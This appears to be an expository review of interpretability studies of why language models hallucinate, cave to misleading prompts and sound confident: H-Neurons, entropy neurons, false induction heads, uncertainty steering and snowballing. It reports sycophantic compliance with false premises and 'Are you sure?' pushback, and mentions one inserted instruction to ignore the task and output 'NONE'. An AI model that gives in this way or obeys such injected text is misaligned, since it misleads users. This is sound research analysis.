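In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that a very small set of neurons makes models comply with a prompt rather than answer truthfully, whether the prompt contains a false premise, a misleading passage or a user's doubt. A neuron here is one of the many units in an MLP layer, each of which adds its own vector to the layer's output.

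The researchers sampled ten answers from each model to each TriviaQA question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever responding that it didn't know. A model's wrong answers to the same question could differ from each other. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the actual answer.

For each neuron $j$ and token $t$, they computed a measure called CETT:

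$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

A neuron's CETT is the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the whole layer's output. If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.2 and the layer's output has length 10, the neuron's CETT is 0.02. CETT measures the size of a contribution but not its direction, so it can't show which answer the neuron makes more likely.

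The researchers averaged CETT over the answer tokens, and separately over all the other tokens. They then trained a classifier to pick out the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else. It estimates the probability of an error as $\hat{p}_i = \sigma(\theta^\top x_i)$, where $x_i$ lists the CETT values, $\theta$ has one weight per neuron and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

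$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \big[ y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i) \log(1-\hat{p}_i) \big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the answer tokens of a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The first part penalises bad predictions. The second part, an L1 penalty, penalises every non-zero weight and so removes most neurons from the classifier. The neurons left with a positive weight are the H-Neurons, at most 0.35 in every thousand.

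The table shows how often the classifiers were right on new answers. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions. The last two columns are about invented entities, such as a medicine that doesn't exist.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented entities | Same, with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 71.3% | 69.5% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
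| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 68.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 63.3% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 67.2% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

On the first three question sets, classifiers built from the same number of random neurons scored between 53% and 68%, always below the H-Neurons of the same model. Results were less consistent on questions about invented entities. Gao and colleagues say that the H-Neurons remained effective there, which is true of five models, but for Llama 3.1 8B they scored 43.1%, below the random neurons. For Mistral 7B, random neurons already reached 80.9%, so the H-Neurons' score of 91.1% is weaker evidence of their effectiveness than it seems.

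### Turning the neurons up and down

To test what H-Neurons cause, the researchers multiplied their activations by a factor $\alpha$ from 0 to 3. Zero deletes their contribution, 1 leaves the model unchanged and 3 triples it. They measured how often each model complied with three kinds of misleading input:

- **False premises.** The questions came from a benchmark called FalseQA. One example asks about the feathers of cats. The model complied if it answered without rejecting the premise.
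- **Misleading context.** The prompt included a made-up passage that contradicted a known fact. The model complied if it chose the answer that the passage supported.
- **Pushback.** The user replied to a correct answer with the same "Are you sure?" objection that Chen and colleagues used. The model complied if it switched to a wrong answer.

Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ on all three tests, and a fourth showed a similar pattern for harmful requests. Averaged over the four tests, the slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, going from deleting the activations to tripling them raised compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones, a modest effect for such a large change.

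Compliance didn't always rise steadily as the neurons were amplified. In some models, compliance with false premises dipped at intermediate settings. Gemma 3 4B gave in to pushback more often at first, then less often as amplification increased further. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push activations outside their normal range. This kind of general damage could also make a model abandon correct answers, but it can't easily explain why deleting the neurons tended to reduce compliance. The deletion results are therefore better evidence than the amplification results.

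The test of misleading context is also hard to interpret, because a person who supplies a passage and asks about it often wants the answer that the passage gives. The model may therefore be right to give that answer, even if the passage is wrong.

When applied to the base versions of the models, the classifiers still separated wrong answers from right ones better than chance. Instruction tuning had also changed the H-Neurons' weights relatively little. The link between these neurons and wrong answers therefore seems to form during pretraining, though this doesn't show that the neurons already caused compliance at that stage.

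These tests recorded whether a model complied, but none measured its confidence, either by the probability of its answer or by the certainty stated in the answer.

### A replication with different neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. The detection result held up. For Gemma, the classifiers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on Natural Questions. They say that two of these results beat the originals, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, which is a different measure.

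It was much less clear that the selected neurons were special. Across the three question sets, the method picked 22 neurons in Gemma, and 19 of them had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unpicked neuron. An L1 penalty makes this likely because, when two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one of them, and which one it keeps depends on small accidents in the data.

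The selected neurons also varied in other checks. When the researchers refitted the classifier on resampled data, the average overlap between the sets of selected neurons was 0.45 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. A different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, gave its highest weights to at most a quarter of the same neurons. No neuron was selected for all three question sets. Yet the classifier trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ, so the signal carried over even though most of the selected neurons differed.

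Cavus and colleagues also suppressed the selected H-Neurons in Gemma, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They describe this as a causal effect beyond that of random neurons because the drop was statistically significant. But the significance test compares suppression with the unmodified model. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the 2.4-point drop may not be specific to H-Neurons.

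Removing neurons linked to errors made the model less accurate, which is also a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce hallucination this way. The drop doesn't necessarily contradict the idea of compliance, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, and a model that answers less readily will lose some correct guesses. Counting refusals separately would show whether that happened. Gao and colleagues also chose their L1 penalty partly to preserve TriviaQA accuracy under suppression, while the replication used a fixed penalty, so the two studies didn't suppress equivalent sets of neurons.

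The replication covers two small models from one family and doesn't test false premises, misleading context or pushback, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original results on compliance.

### One mechanism or several

The replication weakens the claim that H-Neurons are the single mechanism behind compliance. If most of them have close substitutes, the classifier has probably found only some of the neurons involved in a larger pattern of activity. Scaling the activity of those neurons can still change behaviour, but similar changes in four tests don't establish that one mechanism normally drives the behaviour in all four. A general increase in the model's tendency to answer could affect each test for a different reason.

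The work on sycophancy gives a more direct reason to doubt that these errors share a single mechanism. Within the same models, a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" depended largely on different early attention heads. The heads involved with a stated opinion brought in the user's answer, while those involved with "Are you sure?" suppressed the model's own. If two forms of social pressure work so differently, it would be surprising if false premises and misleading passages shared one mechanism with both.

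The two findings could still be compatible. The heads might detect different kinds of pressure but pass their signals to the same later neurons, producing the same tendency to comply. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so someone could test this by ablating the opinion heads, then the pushback heads, and checking whether each step reduces the activity of the same H-Neurons and their correlated substitutes.

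## How the final layers sharpen a prediction

The attention heads that make a model accept a false claim affect which answer it prefers. How strongly it prefers that answer can change separately. In the example about Egypt, doubling the logits 4, 2 and 1 made "2017" more likely without changing the ranking. Halving them makes it less likely, again without changing the ranking:

| Logits | "2017" | "2016" | "I" | Entropy |
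|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.15 bits |
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.76 bits |
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.31 bits |

If every logit is multiplied by a scale $s$, the odds between two tokens become

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{s(z_i - z_j)}$$

The odds of "2017" against "2016" are 7.4 to 1 at the original scale, 55 to 1 at twice that scale, and 2.7 to 1 at half of it.

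Temperature does the same thing, with $s = 1/T$. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can correct an overconfident model by choosing one value of $T$ that brings confidence into line with accuracy. The correction doesn't change accuracy, but it applies equally to every prompt. Some neurons in a model's last layer change the scale by different amounts for different inputs.

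### Entropy neurons

Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, it applies a step called layer normalisation, or LayerNorm:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the current position, and $m(x)$ and $\text{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of its entries. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Because of the division, when the vector gets longer, LayerNorm shrinks all of it, including the part that determines the logits.

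A neuron can therefore make a prediction less certain by adding length in a direction that has no effect on the logits. Suppose the part that determines the logits has length 3, and a neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5. If we ignore the mean and the learned constants, the part that determines the logits comes out of LayerNorm at three fifths of its former size. The logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6, and the probability of "2017" falls from 0.84 to 0.68.

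*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some neurons work this way. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons but hadn't explained how they worked. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, these neurons have large output weights but hardly change the differences between logits. This is odd, because training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful.

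In GPT-2 Small, the matrix that produces the logits turns 768 numbers into 50,257. About a dozen directions in its input have almost no effect on the logits, even though the matrix is large enough to give every direction an effect. The output of the entropy neurons lies almost entirely in those dozen directions.

To test whether the neurons act through LayerNorm, the researchers replaced one neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, $L$. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then did this again while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value:

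$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x) - L(x^{-i})\big|, \qquad \text{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x) - L_{\text{fixed}}(x^{-i})\big|$$

TE is the total effect of neuron $i$, DE is its direct effect, $x^{-i}$ is the vector after the replacement, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens of web text. The share of the effect that passes through LayerNorm is $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$. With a total effect of 0.010 and a direct effect of 0.002, that share is 80%.

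For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some only a small fraction of it. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in all seven models they examined. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In the latter group, much of the effect comes from changing the logits in other ways, so a pure change of scale describes it less well.

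In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) independently tested whether entropy neurons act through LayerNorm's variable divisor. They replaced the divisor with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with the change. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons stopped having any effect, as expected if they act through the divisor. Fine-tuning with LayerNorm still in place also weakened these neurons but did not disable them.

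GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident without LayerNorm. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first ECE as 0.0019, which is outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons can't explain all of the increase, because removing LayerNorm also affects the rest of the network.

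### Softening a confident error

The strongest entropy neuron that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, makes predictions less certain, which they describe as hedging. This raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it by more when the model is wrong. For example, suppose a neuron halves the logits 4, 2 and 1. If the next token is "2017", which has the highest logit, the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.46. If the next token is "I", which has the lowest, the loss falls from 3.17 to 1.96.

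Neuron 2378 showed this pattern on ordinary web text. In one example, GPT-2 confidently continued "Mes" with "otherapy", which was wrong in that text, and the neuron reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B acted in the same direction. The wrong token usually stayed in first place with a lower probability, so neither result means that the model corrected its error.

### Token-frequency neurons

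A model with little to go on can still make a reasonable guess from how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia 410M was less certain, its probabilities tended to be closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$D = \sum_i p^{\text{freq}}_i \log \frac{p^{\text{freq}}_i}{p_i}$$

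They then looked for neurons that change this distance by moving the logits along a single direction, $v$, in which each token's entry is the logarithm of its frequency minus the average logarithm. A push of strength $a$ gives the new logits

$$z'_i = z_i + a v_i$$

Suppose "I" is 20 times as common as "2017" and "2016", which are equally common. A push of 0.5 raises the logit of "I" by about 1.5 relative to the other two. In effect, the logits of "2017", "2016" and "I" are now 4, 2 and 2.5, and their probabilities are 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16. The top token is less likely than before, as it would be with an entropy neuron, but "I" has also overtaken "2016". A push slightly above 1 would put "I" first. Token-frequency neurons can therefore change the model's answer as well as its certainty.

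One token-frequency neuron in Pythia 410M, number 417 in the last layer, unexpectedly made common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This moved the output closer to the overall token frequencies because the model had been predicting common tokens more often than their frequency justified. The researchers also found token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, though in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect on the distance between the output and those frequencies.

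### Repeated text

Models are often very certain when they continue repeated text, largely because of attention heads called induction heads. If "Mr. Smith" appeared earlier and "Mr." has just appeared again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mr." and makes "Smith" more likely.

Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages of web text to make 200-token sequences. GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

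The researchers then capped each neuron's activation during the second copy at its average for the first copy. Capping neuron 2378 reduced entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been raising entropy. Capping two other entropy neurons slightly increased entropy, so those two had been making the predictions a little sharper.

In 1,000 natural passages that contained a repeated run of six tokens, limiting neuron 2378 reduced entropy by up to 20%. The effect may be smaller partly because the repetitions were shorter. Another neuron, 2870, was strongly active only at the start of a repetition, when a different continuation is still quite possible. For example, after a second "Mr.", the next word may be another person's name.

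Induction heads also help activate these neurons. When the researchers forced the main induction head to attend only to the first token of the text, the average activation of neuron 2378 fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output on repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains little information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general sign that the text is repeating. The same average output had little effect during the first copy of the text, which suggests the neuron also depends on a signal from elsewhere.

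On repeated text, limiting the activity of three token-frequency neurons in Pythia 410M made predictions less certain, so these neurons had been sharpening them. One of the three, neuron 417, had the opposite effect on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that the neuron suppresses common tokens, which would sharpen a prediction when the repeated token is rare.

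### False examples in the prompt

Copying from the prompt helps a model when the prompt is right, but it can also make the model repeat the prompt's mistakes. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples, with labels that were either all correct or all wrong. The wrong labels were consistent, so every positive review might be labelled "negative". With 40 examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples suggested, so the examples weren't just confusing it.

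The researchers then used a method called the logit lens, which applies the final LayerNorm and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar for correct and false examples up to about layer 13. After that, it rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. These are the accuracies with false examples after removing various late components:

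| Model | Full model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing whole layers, while removing the late MLP layers made almost no difference. Entropy neurons are in the last MLP layer, so they can't be the main reason GPT-J followed the false examples. The differences for GPT-NeoX are small enough to be noise. Even in GPT-J, removing late layers recovered only part of the accuracy lost to false examples, since the full model reached 65.5% with correct examples.

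Halawi and colleagues also identified heads that copied the false labels, which they called false induction heads. They found them by looking for heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current input. On a toy task, one such head attended to the label "sport" on earlier vegetables when the model had to classify a beet. Silencing the five strongest heads in GPT-J reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% across 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct examples by about 1.3 points. When only half of the labels were wrong, silencing the heads reduced the gap by an average of 15%.

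On the toy task, these heads favoured the false label over the correct one by 6.5 logits on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 665. This figure is good evidence of which label the heads favour, but not of how confident they make the model when it runs. The researchers applied LayerNorm to each head's output on its own, which rescales even a short vector to a standard length. In the running model, the same output is only one part of a much longer vector.

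The model may not be making a mistake, since 40 consistently reversed labels could reasonably mean that the user has redefined the labels. To see whether the model was just learning an arbitrary code, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The middle layers could still classify reviews better than chance with the original words, but not with the letters. The original meaning of the labels therefore affected the middle layers, even though the later layers followed the reversed examples.

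The study measured the model's accuracy but not its certainty. It counted a label as the model's choice when that label's probability was high compared with its usual level. Whether the choice was correct or wrong, the probabilities could strongly favor one label or be nearly even.

### Entropy neurons and copying

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*Context Copying Modulation*, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons also stop a model from copying falsehoods. Their prompts stated a falsehood and then began to repeat it, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could finish with the false answer, the one it had learned in training, or neither. The researchers ablated the entropy neurons, again by replacing their activations with averages, and measured how often the model switched between these three kinds of answer. As a control, they did the same with random sets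 of neurons.

| Model | "Neither" became the false answer | Same, random neurons | Learned answer became the false answer | Same, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

Each percentage is a share of the prompts that originally led to that kind of answer. For example, ablating the neurons changed Phi-1.5's answer for Kentucky's official language from "English" to "Japanese", the answer given in the prompt.

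Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, and in four of the five models, ablating them turned more "neither" answers into copies of the falsehood. The last two columns are more relevant to misleading inputs because they show switches from a learned answer to a false one. Only Phi-1.5 and Mistral made this switch more often than when random neurons were ablated. Overall, ablating entropy neurons changed the kind of answer for only 0.1 to 1.0% of prompts.

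A small effect is expected from the LayerNorm mechanism, because these models always chose the most likely token, and shrinking all the logits equally can't change which token that is. The few switches probably came from the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits. The experiment recorded only the answers, so it can't show whether the neurons made the models less confident in the copied falsehoods.

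### Misleading questions

These mechanisms may contribute to confident answers to misleading questions, but the experiments don't test this directly. Stolfo and colleagues measured certainty on web text and repeated passages, and left question answering for later work. Halawi and colleagues ran a preliminary test closer to an attack, but didn't measure certainty. They inserted an instruction to ignore the task and output "NONE". GPT-NeoX classified the inputs more accurately when they stopped it at layer 20, so the later layers again made the answers worse.

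A question with a false premise may give induction heads something to copy. If the question mentions "Einstein's 1920 Nobel Prize" and the reply starts to repeat that phrase, the earlier text makes "1920" a likely continuation. But most such questions state the falsehood only once, and the reply needn't use the same words. GPT-2's near-certainty on a second copy of 100 tokens is therefore a poor guide to how certain a model will be about a false premise.

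A misleading question might also fail to activate a neuron such as 2378, leaving a wrong prediction sharper than usual. Or the wrong answer might already have such a large lead in the earlier layers that softening makes little difference. Both would give the wrong answer a high probability, the first through the scale of the logits and the second through the gaps between them. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by tracking LayerNorm's divisor while the model answers the same question with and without the misleading text.

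Changes in entropy neurons could also help explain why instruction-tuned models are more certain. Simhi and colleagues found that when tuned models made errors, their first-token probabilities were much higher. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), instruction tuning reduced the entropy of answers and raised stated confidence on every model and benchmark tested, without consistently improving accuracy. On ARC-Easy's science questions, a Llama model became more confident while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

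*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain the difference in confidence. It found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training, and concluded that they can't explain the difference. That conclusion is a little too strong, because neurons with unchanged output weights can still be less active if earlier layers send them different signals.

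## Why the wording stays confident

A model can be undecided between several answers and still state each one without hedging. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), and all three were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

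Sampling partly explains why the wording stays confident. Suppose three cities each have a probability of 0.3 as the answer to a question, and openings such as "I'm not sure" have 0.1. Over many samples, the semantic entropy is about 1.9 bits, which indicates high uncertainty, yet nine replies in ten name a city without hedging. The user sees only one reply, which doesn't show that others would have differed. The wording can reflect this disagreement only if hedges become more likely as the answers spread out, and softmax alone doesn't ensure that.

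### A direction for expressed uncertainty

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely hedging follows disagreement. They define the uncertainty that an answer expresses as

$$\text{VU} = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

where $P$ is the claim, $U$ is the wording of the answer, $C$ is the question, and $\Pr$ is the probability that a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore scores higher than "Bournemouth". In practice, another language model scored several sampled answers to each question, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then compared the result with semantic entropy on three sets of short factual questions. These are the correlations:

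| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The lowest correlations probably exaggerate the mismatch. If a model replies "I don't know" every time, it expresses a lot of uncertainty, but its samples all mean the same thing and so have low semantic entropy. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions. But it declined only 9% on NQ-Open, and the correlation there was still just 0.38. Many wrong answers had high semantic entropy but were worded without hedging. The models nearly always either answered without hedging or refused.

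To find what controls the wording, the researchers picked the questions that drew the most and the least expressed uncertainty from each model. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{uncertain}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{certain}})$$

Each question set gave a direction $r$ at every layer, scaled to length 1. From the middle layers onwards, the two groups separated clearly, and the three question sets gave similar directions. Adding the direction to the activations made the answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less hedged. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two sets.

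The last token of the question comes before the answer, so the model's tone is at least partly predictable before it starts to reply. The direction may also reflect other differences between the two groups of questions, such as how obscure they are. The method could also be partly circular, since a language model both chose the examples and judged the results. To check this, Ji and colleagues extracted the direction in a different way, and they report that their findings held.

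### Whether steering changes more than tone

The researchers then used the direction to make wording match semantic entropy. For a question $x$, the strength of the push was

$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\big(\text{SU}(x) - \text{VU}(x),\ 0,\ \alpha_{\max}\big)$$

where SU is semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and a maximum. If SU is 0.8 and VU is 0.2, the push is 0.6. If the answer already expresses more uncertainty than the samples show, the push is zero.

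The table shows averages over the three question sets, before and after steering. Before steering, hedged wrong answers were so rare that the researchers counted every wrong answer as confident.

| Model | Confident and wrong | Hedged and wrong, after | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
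| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% in relative terms, but no model gave more correct answers. Those errors became refusals or hedged errors, and a few correct answers also became refusals. Steering therefore changed the tone of the answers and how often the models answered, with no sign of a change in knowledge. Ji and colleagues warn that their method doesn't necessarily correct a wrong answer.

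However, the push was never negative, so the method never made a reply more assertive. A model that declines to answer a question may have the right answer available, and subtracting the direction might lead it to give that answer. The researchers did subtract the direction in the earlier test, but they reported only the effect on tone.

The researchers also report a 28.4% improvement in alignment between the two kinds of uncertainty. This figure matches the average relative fall in the share of cases where one kind was above its cut-off and the other was below. That share fell from 41.7% to 21.7% for Mistral, but only from 35.8% to 28.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers computed each push from semantic entropy. The result shows that an outside program can bring the wording into line with the samples, which the unsteered model often fails to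 do.

A control that pushed Llama 3.1 8B in random directions helps show how much this particular direction contributes. On TriviaQA, confident errors fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random pushes and to 19.0% with the real direction, so most of the gain there came from disturbing the model in any direction. On NQ-Open, they fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random pushes and to 26.2% with the real direction. Random pushes also left the expressed uncertainty of wrong answers almost unchanged on all three sets, while the real direction raised it.

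### The user's tone

How certain a user sounds may also affect how certain the reply sounds. A small experiment posted on a forum in 2025 gave the chat version of Llama 2 13B prompts in which the user was either certain or uncertain about a fact. The model replied in a declarative style to 97.5% of the prompts that expressed certainty, but in a tentative style to only 57.5% of those that expressed uncertainty. These percentages are consistent with 40 prompts of each kind.

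The experimenter took the difference as evidence of an internal pull towards confidence. But a declarative reply to a user who sounds certain isn't necessarily mirroring, since most replies are declarative anyway. Neutral prompts would have given a baseline. Doubt from the user also raised the share of tentative replies from at most 2.5% to 57.5%.

In a test, patching the same 20 of the model's 40 layers restored the declarative style with a score of 1.0 and induced the tentative style with a score of 0.9. That gap is too small to show a bias. The overlap is unsurprising because the activations in later layers contain most of what will shape the next words, so patching them should transfer almost any difference in style. The experimenter tested formality as a control and found that it also depended on these 20 layers, though most strongly on the last three.

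One small test of an older model can't show how widely this happens. Larger experiments with firm and tentative users, such as the one by Sakib and colleagues, didn't score how the replies sounded.

### The first token

Whatever sets the tone, the choice between answering and declining is mostly over by the first token. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. Their measure is the gap between the highest logit in each group:

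$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a $\Delta$ of 3.25, which means the most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as the most likely abstaining one. The sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the full reply answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Replies that started as answers rarely turned into abstentions.

$\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The signal that a question was unanswerable was therefore often present but too weak to turn $\Delta$ against answering.

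The researchers then looked for the components behind $\Delta$. They gave each attention head and MLP layer a gate ranging from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and trained all the gates together to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training twice, first with added pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close every gate. A component counted as part of the circuit if its gate stayed closed despite the first pressure or open despite the second. These components typically made up about 5% of the total. Those that promoted abstention tended to be in later layers than those that promoted answering, and Nguyen and colleagues describe them as a correction that is often too weak to reverse the effect of the earlier components.

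Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it also raised wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the extra caution was fairly indiscriminate.

Another result doesn't fit well with the account of an early push and a weak late correction. When the researchers removed the components that supposedly promote answering, the models answered more often, with 31.7% switching from declining to answering and only 3.4% switching the other way. This is probably because the gates sort components by how differently they act on answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they favor answering or declining overall. The labels "answering" and "abstention" are therefore approximate, and the account needs more direct tests.

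This work covers unanswerable questions and leaves out wrong answers to answerable ones. It also doesn't measure hedging, because "Perhaps Leeds" and "Leeds" both count as answers.

### Keeping to an answer once it has begun

After the first token, the model predicts each later token to fit the text before it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, an early study of the consequences, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The sets covered whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

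The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. These questions take more steps to work out than a model can complete in a single token, so the first word was often a guess. The rest of the reply then gave reasons for it. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new session, it said that 13 was not a factor of 9677.

Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims in a new session and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations, because the model made them only to stay consistent with an earlier mistake. The percentages may be somewhat inflated, since the follow-up checks covered only false claims and a general tendency to answer "No" would also have raised them. The low accuracy on the original questions (40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4) is similarly hard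 to interpret, because the right answer was "Yes" for every number question and "No" for every senator and flight question.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering. Their error rates were then zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on prime numbers and at most 30% on flights. About 95% of the remaining errors involved snowballing, now from a false step in the reasoning. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

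Reasoning models do something similar by default. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter before answering and reliably got 1. Delaying the answer helps when the model can work out the result, as it can here, but helps less when the model lacks a needed fact. Later tokens also still depend on the reasoning the model has written.

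*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes both snowballing and errors from false premises to associations that earlier text has strengthened. On this account, a false statement has the same effect whether the user or the model wrote it, so a reply that begins by accepting a misleading question's premise strengthens those associations further.

#### Long answers

In the preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the individual claims in long answers. In the main test, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next one more likely to be unsupported too. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest.

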